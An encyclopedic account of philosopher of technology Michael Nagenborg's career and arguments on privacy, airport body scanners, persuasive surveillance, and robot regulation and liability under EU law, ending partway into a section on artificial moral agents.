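# The career and work of Michael Nagenborg, philosopher of technology

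## Who is Michael Nagenborg, and what posts has he held?

Michael Nagenborg, born in 1968, is a German philosopher of technology at the University of Twente in Enschede, the Netherlands. Philosophers of technology ask how technology shapes human life and what people should want from it. Nagenborg came to the field through the ethics of computing. He wrote first about privacy and the internet, then about robots and security technology. Since moving to the Netherlands, he has worked mostly on cities, design and maps.

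On his staff profile at the University of Twente, Nagenborg describes his subject as the interplay between cities, technologies and human self-understanding. His current projects concern the measuring and mapping of cities, and the relation between philosophy and design. He directs the university's teaching programme RESTS (Reflection on Science, Technology and Society), and from 2020 to 2026 he directed its master's programme in Philosophy of Science, Technology and Society. He has supervised master's theses on topics ranging from the aesthetic value of generative AI in film post-production to how maps can influence what governments do about deprived urban areas. Outside Twente, he is an associate editor of the *Journal of Human-Technology Relations* and a convener of the Design Research Society's group on design ethics.

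The publication list on the same profile mixes his own writing with other people's. It includes doctoral theses by I. H. Rust, B. K. Masinde and I. O. Oluoch, as well as papers with as many as twenty authors. A 2026 chapter on empirical philosophy and design research is one of the few recent items that he wrote alone.

### Karlsruhe

Nagenborg studied philosophy, literature and art history, and worked freelance in film and culture, according to *Nagenborg, Michael 1968-*, an entry in KrimDok, a criminology database at Tübingen. The entry gives no dates or university for these studies. It lists his early specialisms as media theory, subcultures and media ethics, the last including privacy and the "Werther effect", the rise in suicides that can follow reports or stories of a suicide. Some of these interests continue in his selected publications on ethicsandtechnology.eu, which include a 2009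 article on suicide inside computer games and a 2010 chapter on anger and authenticity in heavy metal, both written with C. Hoffstadt.

His first book, *Bausteine zu einer neuen Informationsethik* ("Building blocks for a new information ethics"; Spinner, Nagenborg and Weber, 2001), covered data protection, the internet, communication technology and the information society in 204 pages. A year later the same three edited a collection on kinds of knowledge and the ways societies order them. Its subtitle, as given in Weber's *Publikationsliste*, refers to a "Karlsruhe approach" to integrated knowledge research. The two books suggest that Nagenborg met information ethics as part of a wider inquiry into who may know what, and under which rules. They are weaker evidence for his own views at the time, since he wrote the first and edited the second with two colleagues.

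Nagenborg earned his doctorate in philosophy at the University of Karlsruhe with a thesis on privacy and information technology. The book version is *Privatheit unter den Rahmenbedingungen der IuK-Technologie* ("Privacy under the conditions of information and communication technology"), which he dates to 2006 in the author's note to a 2007 paper.

### Information ethics and Capurro's journal

Information ethics studies how information and communication technology affects people and societies. Much of the field's institutional presence in Germany goes back to Rafael Capurro, a Uruguayan philosopher who taught information management and information ethics at Stuttgart Media University from 1986 to 2009. In *Informationsethik*, Capurro (2004) traced the term to around the early 1980s, when computers spread through bibliographic work and raised new questions about online access to scientific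 documents. Its meaning widened when the internet arrived in the 1990s, and rival names such as "cyberethics" appeared.

Capurro distinguished a wide and a narrow sense of "information ethics". In the wide sense, it covers whatever people can reconstruct as digital information, and how they exchange, combine and use that information. In the narrow sense, which he called *Netzethik*, or internet ethics, it covers human communication in digital networks. In his view, practitioners should describe the structures and power relations that govern how people handle information in different cultures and periods. They should also criticise how moral behaviour develops there, expose myths about information, and help to form a shared "cyberethos" that could later become a basis for legal rules.

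A field about everything digital risks having no clear limits. Capurro granted that the wide concept was blurred, and blamed the reach of digitisation. He defended starting with the internet on the grounds that the work had to begin with some object and the internet posed one of the newest challenges. This explains the choice of a first topic, but not where the field stops. That question was still open in 2018, when the goals of his own centre, as reproduced in ICIE's *Leading the Field Since 1999*, included asking whether a taxonomy of the field was "possible or even desirable".

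That centre is the International Center for Information Ethics (ICIE), which Capurro created in 1999 with a small group of friends and colleagues. It was mainly an online community, with early American partners at Yale University Library. In 2001 it agreed to cooperate with the Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe, the city where Nagenborg earned his doctorate. The Center for Art and Media provided a new website design and management support. Symposia and a book series followed, and membership eventually passed 300, according to the ICIE archive.

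The journal grew out of one of those symposia. In *On IJIE*, Capurro, Hausmanninger and Weil (2004) recalled planning a meeting for October 2004 and wanting to make its papers freely available online. They launched the *International Journal of Information Ethics* that June and accepted contributions in English, German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. They described it as "not primarily a philosophical journal" and hoped for readers and authors from computer science, economics, media studies and politics as well. A year later they renamed it the *International Review of Information Ethics* because another journal had a similar name.

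Nagenborg wrote for the journal almost from the start. His publication list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, includes an essay on privacy and terror in the second issue, reviews of two books on computer games in 2005, and a 2006 article with Mahha El-Faddagh on who owns a patient's genetic information.

In June 2005 he was guest editor of the journal's third issue, on search engines. Nagenborg (2005), in *On IRIE Vol. 3*, opened with a recent German book, *Die Google-Gesellschaft* ("The Google Society"), which called search engines a new universal interface between people and information. He thought readers could reasonably dispute that, and he made a more modest case for the topic. He argued that if information ethicists had nothing to say about the most heavily used services on the internet, which earned billions of dollars a month, it was unclear what they could say about the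 internet at all.

The issue combined philosophy with regulation. Christoph Neuberger reported on the German debate about regulating search engines, and Nagenborg included an English translation of a code of conduct from a research project for the Bertelsmann Foundation. Four essays covered political and ethical problems of search, users' trust in search engines, the relation of search engines to the ethical subject, and the privacy of personal information that is already public. Nagenborg conceded that these were not a complete practical philosophy of search engines. He also pointed to a gap, the economics of the business, where a new "ecosystem" of smaller suppliers was forming around Google and Yahoo.

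The journal's online contents page, International Review of Information Ethics' *Vol. 3 (2005): Search Engines* (2005), credits this editorial to Capurro, but the printed text has two parts. Nagenborg signed the part on search engines, and Capurro signed a supplement on the remaining articles together with Thomas Hausmanninger, Karsten Weber and Felix Weil, so the main argument is Nagenborg's. The editorial is also the piece of his editing with the clearest outside recognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics* cites "Nagenborg 2005" as an example of the few publications philosophers had contributed on the ethics of search engines.

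He soon moved from guest editor to the regular team. He was not among the four editors who signed the 2005 supplement, but PhilPeople lists him with Capurro, Johannes Britz and others on the 2007 volume on African information ethics, which suggests he joined in between. Looking back on the journal's first fifteen years in *On IRIE Vol. 28*, Capurro (2020) thanked four editors by name, including Nagenborg. By then Capurro had handed over both institutions, and the journal had moved to the University of Alberta in Canada.

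### The city issue of 2010

The twelfth issue, published in March 2010, is more relevant to Nagenborg's later work. Its theme was "ICT and the City" (ICT is information and communication technology), and he edited it with Anders Albrechtslund, Martin Klamt and David Murakami Wood. In the introduction, *On IRIE Vol. 12*, they set out to explain why a journal about information should cover streets and buildings (Nagenborg, Albrechtslund, Klamt et al., 2010).

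The four editors began from the claim that information always needs a material carrier, such as a book or a sheet of paper. People keep many of these carriers in cities and meet there to talk, so cities shaped the flow of information long before computers did. A city is therefore like a medium, and people tend not to notice media. Readers attend to the text and forget the book, and viewers notice the television set only when it breaks. The editors thought that people had likewise stopped noticing the city in everyday life, and that it had no prominent place in Western philosophy. They suggested that studying the digital systems built into cities might draw the attention of ethics back to the city itself.

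The editors themselves acknowledged that describing conversation as "exchanging information" takes a technological view of it and reduces it to bits and bytes. They accepted that this could be called reductionist, but kept the vocabulary because it helped them compare older cities with computerised ones. That is a fair defence of a research method, but it leaves open how much of city life the method misses. Their own list of what a city offers includes spontaneity and the built remains of the past, which are rather awkward to describe in terms of production and distribution.

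The journal published only four articles on the theme, which its editors said was because they preferred quality over quantity. One, by Torin Monahan and Jennifer Mokos, examined systems that monitor water and air, and showed how technical protocols can hide judgements about what the public needs. In the same issue, the editors discussed geographic information systems, the software that stores and analyses map data. They thought such systems might let residents take part in planning, but might equally encourage technocratic thinking. Nagenborg was still working in Tübingen then, so his interest in cities and mapping predates his job at Twente.

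### From Tübingen to Twente

Nagenborg worked at the University of Tübingen from 2007 to 2013, according to *Michael Nagenborg*, his member page at 4TU.Ethics and Technology, the Dutch technical universities' shared ethics centre. He was at the Research Centre for Security Ethics, part of the university's International Centre for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities. Security ethics is the moral study of security measures and technologies, including any loss of freedom, justice and privacy they cause. In February 2011 he obtained a grant from the German federal research ministry with Regina Ammicht Quinn and a third colleague, whose curriculum vitae LMU (2025) hosts.

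The starting date of Nagenborg's Tübingen post is slightly uncertain. *Artificial moral agents* (Nagenborg, 2007), published in September of that year, still listed his address as the Institute for Philosophy at Karlsruhe. He had consulted the paper's online sources on 8 July, so he may have finished it that summer and moved in the autumn, or he may have left an old address in place. Either would fit a 2007 start at Tübingen.

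Neither the Twente profile nor the 4TU biography gives the year he moved to Enschede. He had moved by 2017, when *ICT and the City*, the announcement of a track at the CEPE/ETHICOMP 2017 conference, gave a Twente email address for him. He chaired the track with Shane Epting and Albrechtslund, his co-editor from 2010, and they reused the title of the journal issue for a session on smart cities.

His earliest known title at Twente is assistant professor for philosophy of technology. It appears on *Nagenborg Michael*, an undated member page from the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT), and in the bookseller Akademibokhandeln's copy of the author's note to *Technology and the City*, a volume he co-edited in 2021. The 4TU page, also undated, lists him as an associate professor, so he was probably promoted around 2021 or later.

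His outside appointments changed along with his research subject. He sat on the management committee of Living in Surveillance Societies, a European research network, and advised a Nordic centre on security technologies and social values. Both roles were related to his work at Tübingen. From 2014 to 2018 he was a substitute member of the management team of CYBERPARKS, a European network on digital technology and public spaces, which combined his older interest in information technology with his newer one in cities. He was on INSEIT's board from 2014 to 2016. He then advised its4land, a European project on mapping land rights, from 2016 to 2020, and sat on the ethics committee of Twente's faculty for geo-information science. From 2017 to 2024 he co-directed the international Philosophy of the City research group.

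Nagenborg still does some teaching in his first field. The University of Twente lists him as teaching Computer Ethics in 2025–2026, along with courses on social sustainability and on the philosophy and sociology of technology.

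## What did he argue about privacy, surveillance and security?

Nagenborg's doctoral thesis came out in 2005 as *Das Private unter den Rahmenbedingungen der IuK-Technologie*, although he has since cited it with *Privatheit* ("privacy") in place of *Das Private* ("the private"). The book took up the claim, common at the time, that the spread of computers endangers private life. Nagenborg (2005) took this claim to suggest, in the introduction (*Einleitung*), that the concept of the private has something to do with information, though it was harder to say what. The introduction quotes the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, who thought the notion of privacy had so far resisted analysis, and Scott McNealy of Sun Microsystems, who told people that they had no privacy anyway and should get over it.

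Nagenborg's later short paper *Designing Spheres of Informational Justice* summarises the position he reached in the book. He argued that no area of life is private by nature. People have to claim privacy, often with reasons, and others have to respect the claim. People therefore maintain the border between private and public together, a process he called interactive. Because this process requires conduct guided by norms, he considered privacy a subject for ethics. Information is better understood here as one of the things people keep behind the border, not as part of the definition of privacy.

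He thought that people increasingly had to give reasons for their claims to privacy. Manners had once done much to protect privacy, because a person could let others know to keep their distance. Online, people often do not know how to signal that what they are doing is private, or how to keep their distance from others.

One solution is to let each person decide, with technical tools, what to disclose to whom. Nagenborg named the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig, who had written about privacy as property, as a prominent supporter. Nagenborg rejected this solution because he saw privacy as a social good. He argued that people who claim privacy owe others convincing reasons, and that whoever decides what is private also decides what is public, which concerns every member of society. He was also convinced that the many ideas of privacy share a common core. The short paper does not describe that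 core, which is a weakness because he relied on it to keep his view from becoming relativist.

In "Privacy and Terror", an essay from 2004, he had already asked where the reasons for privacy come from. The essay discusses the habit of pointing to totalitarian states that abused personal data. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he wanted to know whether people can debate the need for privacy, and its limits, without this extreme example. He also aimed to show that the experience of terror had been fundamental to the European tradition. Terror may explain why Europeans came to value privacy so highly, but people may still be able to make a good case for privacy without it, as when a patient objects to her employer reading her medical file.

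### Spheres of informational justice

Nagenborg used the case of the doctor and the employer in the same short paper, which he followed with a 2009 article of the same title. Both start from *Spheres of Justice* (1983) by the American political philosopher Michael Walzer. Walzer held that there are many social goods, such as money, office, education, political power and free time, and that each should have its own rules of distribution. He accepted that some people may have more of one good than others do, but objected when that inequality gives them a considerable advantage in another good, for example when money buys political power.

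Van den Hoven applied this idea to personal data in 1999 and proposed analysing privacy in terms of "informational injustice". In 2004 Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information technology, drew on both men for her account of privacy as "contextual integrity". She argued that each social context has its own norms for collecting and processing personal information, so exchanging information between contexts needs particular attention.

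Suppose a warehouse worker tells her doctor about a chronic illness. She expects the doctor to record it and perhaps inform a specialist. If the record reaches her employer, who then passes her over for promotion, a disadvantage in health has become a disadvantage in position and income. In Walzer's terms, inequality has crossed from one sphere into another; in Nissenbaum's, the information has left the context whose norms governed it. Neither explanation depends on the information being secret, since the doctor, the specialist and the receptionist may all know it.

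The sphere model differs most from the idea of individual control when people agree to disclosure. The employer might, for example, ask every applicant to sign a release for their medical records. If privacy means only that each person decides what to disclose, nobody has wronged the applicants who sign. On the sphere model there is still a problem, because their health now affects their chance of a job, and anyone who refuses to sign may be turned down.

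Nagenborg wrote that people expect information not to pass from the medical to the economic sphere "without good reason". A bus company, for example, may have a good reason to know that a driver has seizures. Separating the spheres does not determine whether the company has one, so the model needs another standard for when information may pass between them.

Nagenborg found other difficulties himself, and did not think it was enough to refer to Walzer. The main difficulty is determining how many spheres there are and how to separate them. A company doctor, for instance, works in both medicine and business. Another difficulty is relativism. Walzer thought that only a community itself can decide what counts as a social good within it, and critics objected that this leaves no basis for judging a community from outside. Walzer answered in a preface to the German edition that he also supported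 a minimum theory of human rights.

Walzer's book also discusses neither privacy nor information technology, so it is unclear where privacy belongs in the scheme. Nagenborg listed three possibilities:

- Privacy is itself a social good. A society would then have to ask who has too little of it, as it does with money or education.
- Privacy is closely connected to one or more other goods. How much protection people need would then depend on the sphere, and medical privacy would have a different basis from privacy at work.
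- Privacy is a human right. It would then belong to the minimum that every community owes people, whatever its members happen to value.

The list is his, and the consequences show what depends on the choice. He did not choose, and said he mainly wanted to stimulate debate. His not choosing is a little surprising, since he had called privacy a social good earlier in the same paper. He may have meant the term more loosely there, as something in which everyone has a stake.

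He defended the model mostly on practical grounds. He thought it could help people design information systems that build up a sphere and keep it separate from others. In the abstract of the later article, *Designing spheres of informational justice*, Nagenborg (2009) described this as looking at privacy in terms of Walzer's "art of separation", where information infrastructures meet institutions. A simple case would be a hospital database with no connection to employers' systems. Medical confidentiality is an institution, and keeping the systems unconnected is a feature of the infrastructure that supports it.

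The slides for a 2016 talk by Thilo Hagendorff, who had worked with Nagenborg at Tübingen, point to a serious problem with this. In *Informationskontrolle und smarte Technologien* (Hagendorff, 2016), he accepted that control over information helps to keep social contexts apart, citing Walzer, van den Hoven and Nissenbaum. But he argued that people are losing that control, because IT security always has gaps and hackers and surveillance agencies exploit them. The hope that good design could guarantee the separation looks much weaker after this objection, but the moral part of the sphere model survives, since it can still explain why a leak of medical records is wrong.

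### The body scanner projects

At Tübingen, Nagenborg worked on the ethics of airport body scanners as a staff member of THEBEN, a project on terahertz scanners that ran from October 2007 to December 2010. Regina Ammicht Quinn directed the project and Benjamin Rampp coordinated it. Terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and far-infrared light, pass through clothing and reveal the naked body. According to *THEBEN*, the project page of Tübingen's ethics centre (IZEW), they can also reveal ceramic knives, plastic explosives and explosive liquids without the health risk of X-rays.

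The German Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded THEBEN under its civil security research programme. The ministry also funded five projects to develop scanners, and THEBEN's ethicists accompanied all five. In their final report, *THEBEN*, Ammicht Quinn, Rampp and colleagues (2011) described their method as ethics acting as a partner in the design of technology, a description they took from a 2009 publication by Nagenborg. Ethicists who use this method discuss moral problems with the developers during development rather than waiting to judge the finished product.

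Ethicists who work beside the engineers can raise concerns before anyone has built the design, when it is easier to change. But working so closely with the engineers, with money from the same source, may make it hard for them to say that nobody should build the thing. The THEBEN team left room for a refusal by writing its criteria for a "possible" use of scanners. However, it took the developers' performance targets as given, because it could not assess how well the scanners worked. The team acknowledged that a scanner that missed its targets would offer less security to weigh against its drawbacks. This caveat is important because the moral case for a scanner depends on its finding weapons.

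The team treated security as a basic need and held that providing it is a moral duty. But security can come at the expense of other goods, and in their report the team named freedom, privacy and justice as the most prominent ones to weigh against it. This is in some tension with the funding programme's aim of increasing security without restricting citizens' freedom. The team assumed that some trade-offs would remain and that someone had to decide which were acceptable.

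Much of the report's theory is about why demands for security keep growing. Ammicht Quinn and colleagues described a "security paradox" in which societies need some insecurity to develop, but tolerate it less and less as they do, and so look to law, technology or even ethics for more protection. The team also warned against treating health, education and the environment as security issues, because people may then deal with them through confrontation instead of cooperation. Part of this discussion came from an earlier paper by Nagenborg and three of his colleagues.

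Fear is a large part of the team's explanation. German politicians and the public largely rejected "naked scanners" in 2008, but the scanners became acceptable after a failed attack and new fears of further ones. The team found this paradoxical, since flying was the safest way to travel. But flying may be safe partly because of security checks, and a good safety record does not show whether a new check would be worthwhile. The team also cited a count of British newspapers in which uses of the phrase "at risk" rose from 2,037 in 1994 to 18,003 in 2000. This shows a change in how journalists wrote, which is only indirect evidence of how afraid people were.

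The team made recommendations for future research policy on scanners and for their possible introduction. It based them on an analysis of how and in what setting operators would use a scanner, what alternatives there were and which groups of people it would affect. On this approach, a general verdict on body scanners would be too crude, because whether a machine is acceptable depends on the conditions of its use. The team also wrote a guide to ethics and security technology for researchers and policymakers, and a separate report on how scanners affect the mobility of people with disabilities.

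The next project, KRETA, focused on that last subject. The same ministry funded it, Ammicht Quinn again directed it, and Nagenborg coordinated it with Andreas Wolkenstein. The project flyer, IZEW's *KRETA*, gives as the starting point THEBEN's finding that body scanners work with a socially produced norm of what a body looks like and register departures from it as possible threats. When a traveller has a prosthesis, for example, the scanner detects something unusual and the traveller has to explain it.

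Privacy software can make this problem more visible. It searches the scan and marks anything suspicious on a simple figure, so a stranger typically doesn't have to look at the traveller's naked image. But the software must then classify what it finds as suspicious or not. According to IZEW's project description, *KRETA*, scanners with privacy software more often than not identify "atypical" bodies as abnormal and therefore as potentially dangerous. So software that protects most travellers' privacy can subject a minority to extra searches and questions.

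KRETA set out to establish whether scanners and other security technologies systematically disadvantage people with unusual bodies. The project also covered travellers with limited mobility and those who refuse a scan for religious or other reasons. The researchers also wanted to know how scanners affect people's sense of their own bodies, and what shapes public attitudes to scanners. They bought a scanner, which was ready for use in Tübingen from September 2011, and used it to run a series of psychological studies and to produce images for close analysis. They also conducted interviews and observation at an airport.

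The moral question behind the studies was whether society may ask some people to give up more freedom, privacy or justice than others for everyone's security. IZEW presented this as a conflict between a safe society and an inclusive one, and planned to separate the problems that engineers could solve from those that needed social change. For example, better software might recognise a prosthesis, but a traveller who objects to the scan itself would still need another way through the checkpoint.

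### Surveillance and persuasion

While working on scanners, Nagenborg also wrote on his own about a milder kind of surveillance, which people meet in advertising and apps. He began with a German essay, *Überwachen und Überreden* (Nagenborg, 2010), whose title means "surveillance and persuasion" and plays on the German title of Michel Foucault's *Discipline and Punish*. In it, he adopted the Canadian sociologist David Lyon's broad definition of surveillance as collecting and processing personal data, then using the results to influence or manage the people concerned. The definition covers supermarket loyalty cards as well as police databases. Nagenborg stressed that this kind of surveillance is ambivalent, and that a surveillance society is not the same as an Orwellian surveillance state.

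Collecting the data and using it to influence people can be criticised separately. Nagenborg gave the example of a company that uses geographical data to decide where to place newspaper advertisements. The advertisement itself may be harmless, but the data collection may still be objectionable, depending on whether the company relied on general knowledge about postcode areas or on detailed records of people's movements that it had compiled in secret. In other cases, the data may be unobjectionable while the way of influencing people is wrong.

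He used Foucault's distinction between power and violence to explain what could be wrong with it. Someone who exercises power tries to steer what others do, but they remain free to resist. Someone who uses violence treats a person like a thing. Nagenborg proposed the term "symbolic violence" for communication that aims to produce a behaviour directly and gives people no chance to resist, though he admitted that this was not the term's usual meaning. He did not claim that any existing technology could do this, but he thought it was already morally relevant that people use surveillance to minimise others' chance of resisting.

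This emphasizes what designers intend, which has the advantage that critics need not prove a technique works. It also makes the boundary rather hard to draw, because almost every advertiser would like to meet less resistance, and so would public health campaigners. Nagenborg discussed the book *Nudge* by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who suggest that cafeterias should arrange food so that customers are more likely to pick healthy dishes. He left open when effective design becomes symbolic violence. He was more worried about social networks that learn from users' data how to keep them using the service, and so get them to reveal still more. He asked whether such technologies were desirable or "simply unfair".

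The 2014 article applied this to people who choose to have a device monitor them. Persuasive technologies are systems designed to change what users think or do, such as an app that counts steps and urges its owner to walk more. In the abstract of *Surveillance and persuasion*, Nagenborg (2014) argued that even some forms of self-imposed persuasive surveillance may be unethical, and that the evaluation of surveillance should therefore not be limited to privacy. The two-step definition helps to explain why. Someone who installs the app has agreed to the data collection, so a complaint about informational privacy has little force. But the app also uses the data to influence them, and agreeing to the collection does not show that every method of influence is fair.

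A good reply is that people often know they will be weak later and make arrangements in advance. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Philosophers call this pre-commitment, and Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound*, which Nagenborg cites, is a well-known study of it. If a smoker sets up an app to nag her whenever she goes near a tobacco shop, the pressure comes from her own decision, so forbidding the app in the name of her freedom would seem perverse.

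Nagenborg accepted much of this and argued that persuasive technologies may be useful for pre-commitment. He saw ethical problems where persuasive surveillance serves to make users more compliant, to obtain their consent more easily or to make it harder for them to leave the system. The first two cases fit the reply's reasoning, because pre-commitment justifies pressure on the grounds that the person chose it freely beforehand, and a system that influences that choice undermines the justification.

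The third case is more difficult because pre-commitment works by making it harder to opt out. When Ulysses begged his men to release him, they tied him tighter, as he had told them to. So making it harder to opt out cannot be wrong in itself, and it must matter who does it and why. The smoker who asks an app to ignore her pleas for a week has chosen that restriction herself, whereas a company that hides the cancel button imposes one on her to keep her subscription.

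Nissenbaum's contextual integrity gave Nagenborg a way to judge where data may go, but in 2010 he left open the question of when influencing people becomes unfair. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) deals with this question by trying to define online manipulation and separate it from persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging.

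## What did he argue about robots and artificial moral agents?

Nagenborg began working on robots at Karlsruhe, before the scanner projects. He took part in ETHICBOTS, an EU project from 2005 to 2008 on the ethics of close contact between people and machines. It covered robots, software agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) and bionic devices inside the body. In *The Quest for Roboethics*, Capurro (2011) listed the project's main issues, including discrimination, accountability for autonomous systems, unintended military uses and people's emotional bonds with machines.

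The project also produced policy advice for the EU, *Ethically Motivated Recommendations for EU Policies and Regulations concerning Robotics* (Weber, Capurro and colleagues, 2008), on robots and their convergence with bionics and software agents. (This is Jutta Weber, not the Karsten Weber of Nagenborg's first book.) It has ten authors, listed alphabetically after Weber, so Nagenborg's eighth place doesn't indicate how much he contributed. A four-author paper from the same project, which lists Nagenborg first, is a better guide to his views.

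### Rules for robots in Europe

In *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe* (2008), Nagenborg, Capurro, Jutta Weber and Christoph Pingel surveyed the rules that already applied to robots. They found few rules that mentioned robots, but many that could apply to them, on subjects from machine safety to arms exports.

The four authors assumed that robots are not persons and have no rights, mainly because they did not expect this to change soon. The writer David Levy had predicted that in some decades almost every household would have a robot, and that society would then need a new branch of "robotic law". The authors replied that this was far from the case, and that even those who expected a fundamental change placed it in the distant future. They did not rule out artificial persons in principle, or some special legal status for robots. Their argument is therefore provisional, and has little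 force against someone who thinks artificial persons are close.

They took the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as their standard. The Charter begins with human dignity, which its official explanations call the real basis of fundamental rights. They concluded that Europeans were unlikely to accept robots as "artificial humans" without considerable resistance. This prediction about law and opinion does not show that a legal status for robots would harm anyone's dignity. They also acknowledged that fundamental rights mainly protect citizens against public authorities, and that it is hard to tell how far the Charter binds anyone else, such as a robot manufacturer.

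The Charter was more useful for judging particular uses. Some old or ill people have hardly anyone to talk to except their nurses, so Nagenborg and his co-authors thought that replacing those nurses with machines might need special justification. They also asked whether engineers, who must already design safety into a machine, should have to do the same for privacy.

The American roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that regulation could work. He predicted that rich and ill people would want machines inside their bodies, and that there would always be "leaky places" where governments did not enforce the rules. Nagenborg and his co-authors answered that the same reasoning would lead governments to give up regulating drugs and weapons. They added that many relevant rules already existed, so it was just as reasonable to ask whether these were too strict. The comparison with drugs shows that a rule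 can be worth having even if some people evade it, but the size of the illegal drug trade is not very reassuring about enforcement.

### Why the trolley problem is a poor guide to law

In "Why Machine Ethics?" (2006), Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit asked what a computer should do if it were driving a runaway trolley towards five workers and could steer it towards one worker instead. Nagenborg and his co-authors thought this example did not help with regulation, because the law should require every possible step to prevent such a situation.

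They also argued from a February 2006 ruling in which the German Constitutional Court struck down a provision that allowed the state to shoot down a plane if someone was going to use it as a weapon. The court held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as objects by using their deaths to save others. The authors inferred that no law could establish in principle that a few people may be sacrificed for many, or many for a few.

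The inference is somewhat hasty. The court was ruling on a deliberate killing by the state. In the trolley case, the lone worker's death does nothing to save the five, who would be just as safe if the side track were empty. And however much engineers do to prevent collisions, they still have to decide how a vehicle should behave when one is unavoidable. But the authors were right that a law against treating people as objects cannot simply require machines to choose whichever option kills fewer people.

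They did not object to building norms into machines, especially for safety. They noted that US courts ruled in 1975 and 1981 that a pilot who fails to use the autopilot in a crisis may be negligent. So the law does not always prefer a human decision to an automatic one.

### The robotic divide

Nagenborg and his co-authors used the term "robotic divide" for the inequality between people who have robots and people who don't. They accepted that replacing people with robots can be good for human rights. For example, the United Arab Emirates and other countries had begun to use robots instead of children as jockeys in camel races, and a United Nations committee on children's rights welcomed the change in Qatar.

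But they were wary of justifying robots as a way to relieve people of inhumane work. If only rich countries can afford the robots, people in poor countries may have to go on doing that work. Yet if a rich country calls a job unfit for humans, that is also a reason why people elsewhere shouldn't do it. They made a similar argument about industrial robots, which may keep factories from moving abroad. This counts as saving jobs only if jobs at home matter more than jobs in other countries.

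Remote control can widen the divide in other ways. A surgeon who operates through a robot could leave a poor country and still treat patients there, which might encourage more doctors to emigrate. A company could have someone in the EU steer a robot in a country with weaker rules on workplace safety. In war, the side with robots would also control much of the video evidence of what happened.

### Who pays after an accident?

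The paper's main proposal concerns robots that learn. Suppose a pharmacy's delivery robot adjusts its routes with experience. It turns onto a cycle path and hits a cyclist, who breaks her wrist.

Under the proposal, the burden of proof would fall on the pharmacy, as the robot's keeper, rather than on her. The pharmacy could show that it had not been careless by proving that it had followed the producer's operating instructions, and responsibility would then pass to the producer. The robot might also carry a "black box" that recorded its behaviour. A body set up by developers and producers would examine the box, and might find that the robot had learned from several quiet mornings to treat the path as empty.

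Nagenborg and colleagues argued that a robot's producer could not escape responsibility by saying that the robot had taught itself. They thought this excuse would conflict with how engineers see their profession, and quoted the code of the engineers' association IEEE, in which members accept responsibility for decisions that affect public safety.

The industry body is an example of what the authors called meta-regulation. Under this approach, the law sets a fixed framework, and developers and producers run their own body to decide what responsible development requires. The authors wanted legal certainty for developers, but also rules flexible enough for inventions that nobody could foresee.

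One worry is that the body would be investigating its own members, and the authors did not explain how it would stay independent. Another is that a producer, who writes the instructions, could tell keepers never to use the robot near cyclists, which would put almost every keeper in breach. A court or regulator would have to decide which instructions were reasonable.

The authors also considered accidents that a robot causes indirectly. If the cyclist had swerved to avoid the robot and fallen, the authors would have treated the pharmacy like a dog owner. Under German law, owners who fail to supervise their dogs can be responsible for road accidents the dogs cause.

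In a 2001 book on robotics, Thomas Christaller, who later worked on the ETHICBOTS recommendations, and his co-authors doubted that liability for animals was a suitable model for robots. Nagenborg and colleagues replied that national rules on dogs had become much more detailed. That does not really answer the doubt, because people know roughly what dogs do. Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini, whose abstract Capurro reprinted, argued that robots which combine learning with reasoning and planning can interact with people in ways that no other non-human system has. Dogs also have no manufacturer, whereas a manufacturer's faulty update could make thousands of robots misbehave on the same day. The comparison works best for the keeper's duty to supervise and is of little help in deciding what the producer owes.

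### EU law today

The EU is replacing both of the main laws that the authors applied to robot accidents. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The product liability directive of 1985 will continue to apply to older ones.

If the delivery robot came onto the market in 2027, the cyclist could claim against its manufacturer. She would have to prove that the robot was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. But once she had made a plausible case, the court would have to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and would presume a defect if the manufacturer failed to disclose it. The court would also have to presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made proving it excessively difficult and she could show that the defect or link was likely.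 The manufacturer could try to rebut either presumption.

The directive treats software as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the defect was caused by software the manufacturer still controlled. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. This could matter a great deal for robots whose behaviour is hard to predict.

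Like the 2008 proposal, the directive makes things easier for injured people. It helps them prove their case against the manufacturer, whereas the 2008 proposal puts the burden of proof on the keeper. Under the directive, a judge handles the evidence, with no role for an industry body. National law still determines whether the pharmacy is liable as keeper.

The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. In October, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

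A new regulation on machine safety will replace the 2006 machinery directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Since July 2026, the technical duties for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act have no longer applied directly to machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may rely on technical standards under the AI Act to show that they comply.

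These standards are probably the closest thing to meta-regulation in current EU law, since legislators set the essential requirements and leave much of the detail to the standards. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the July change, gives late standards as one reason complying with the AI Act had been harder than expected. Meta-regulation could fail in the same way, because a framework gives developers little certainty until someone fills in the details.

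### What is an artificial moral agent?

Nagenborg wrote "Artificial moral agents" (2007) alone, for the journal's volume on African information ethics. He focused on software because he thought the humanlike look of some robots might tempt readers to accept them as artificial persons.

Nagenborg began with the difference between a program and an agent. Developers design a program as a tool for people to use, and an agent as a partner to interact with. The user delegates a task to the agent, which responds to its surroundings and decides when and how to act. He thought the distinction was most useful during development, because it is often hard to tell whether a finished product is an agent.

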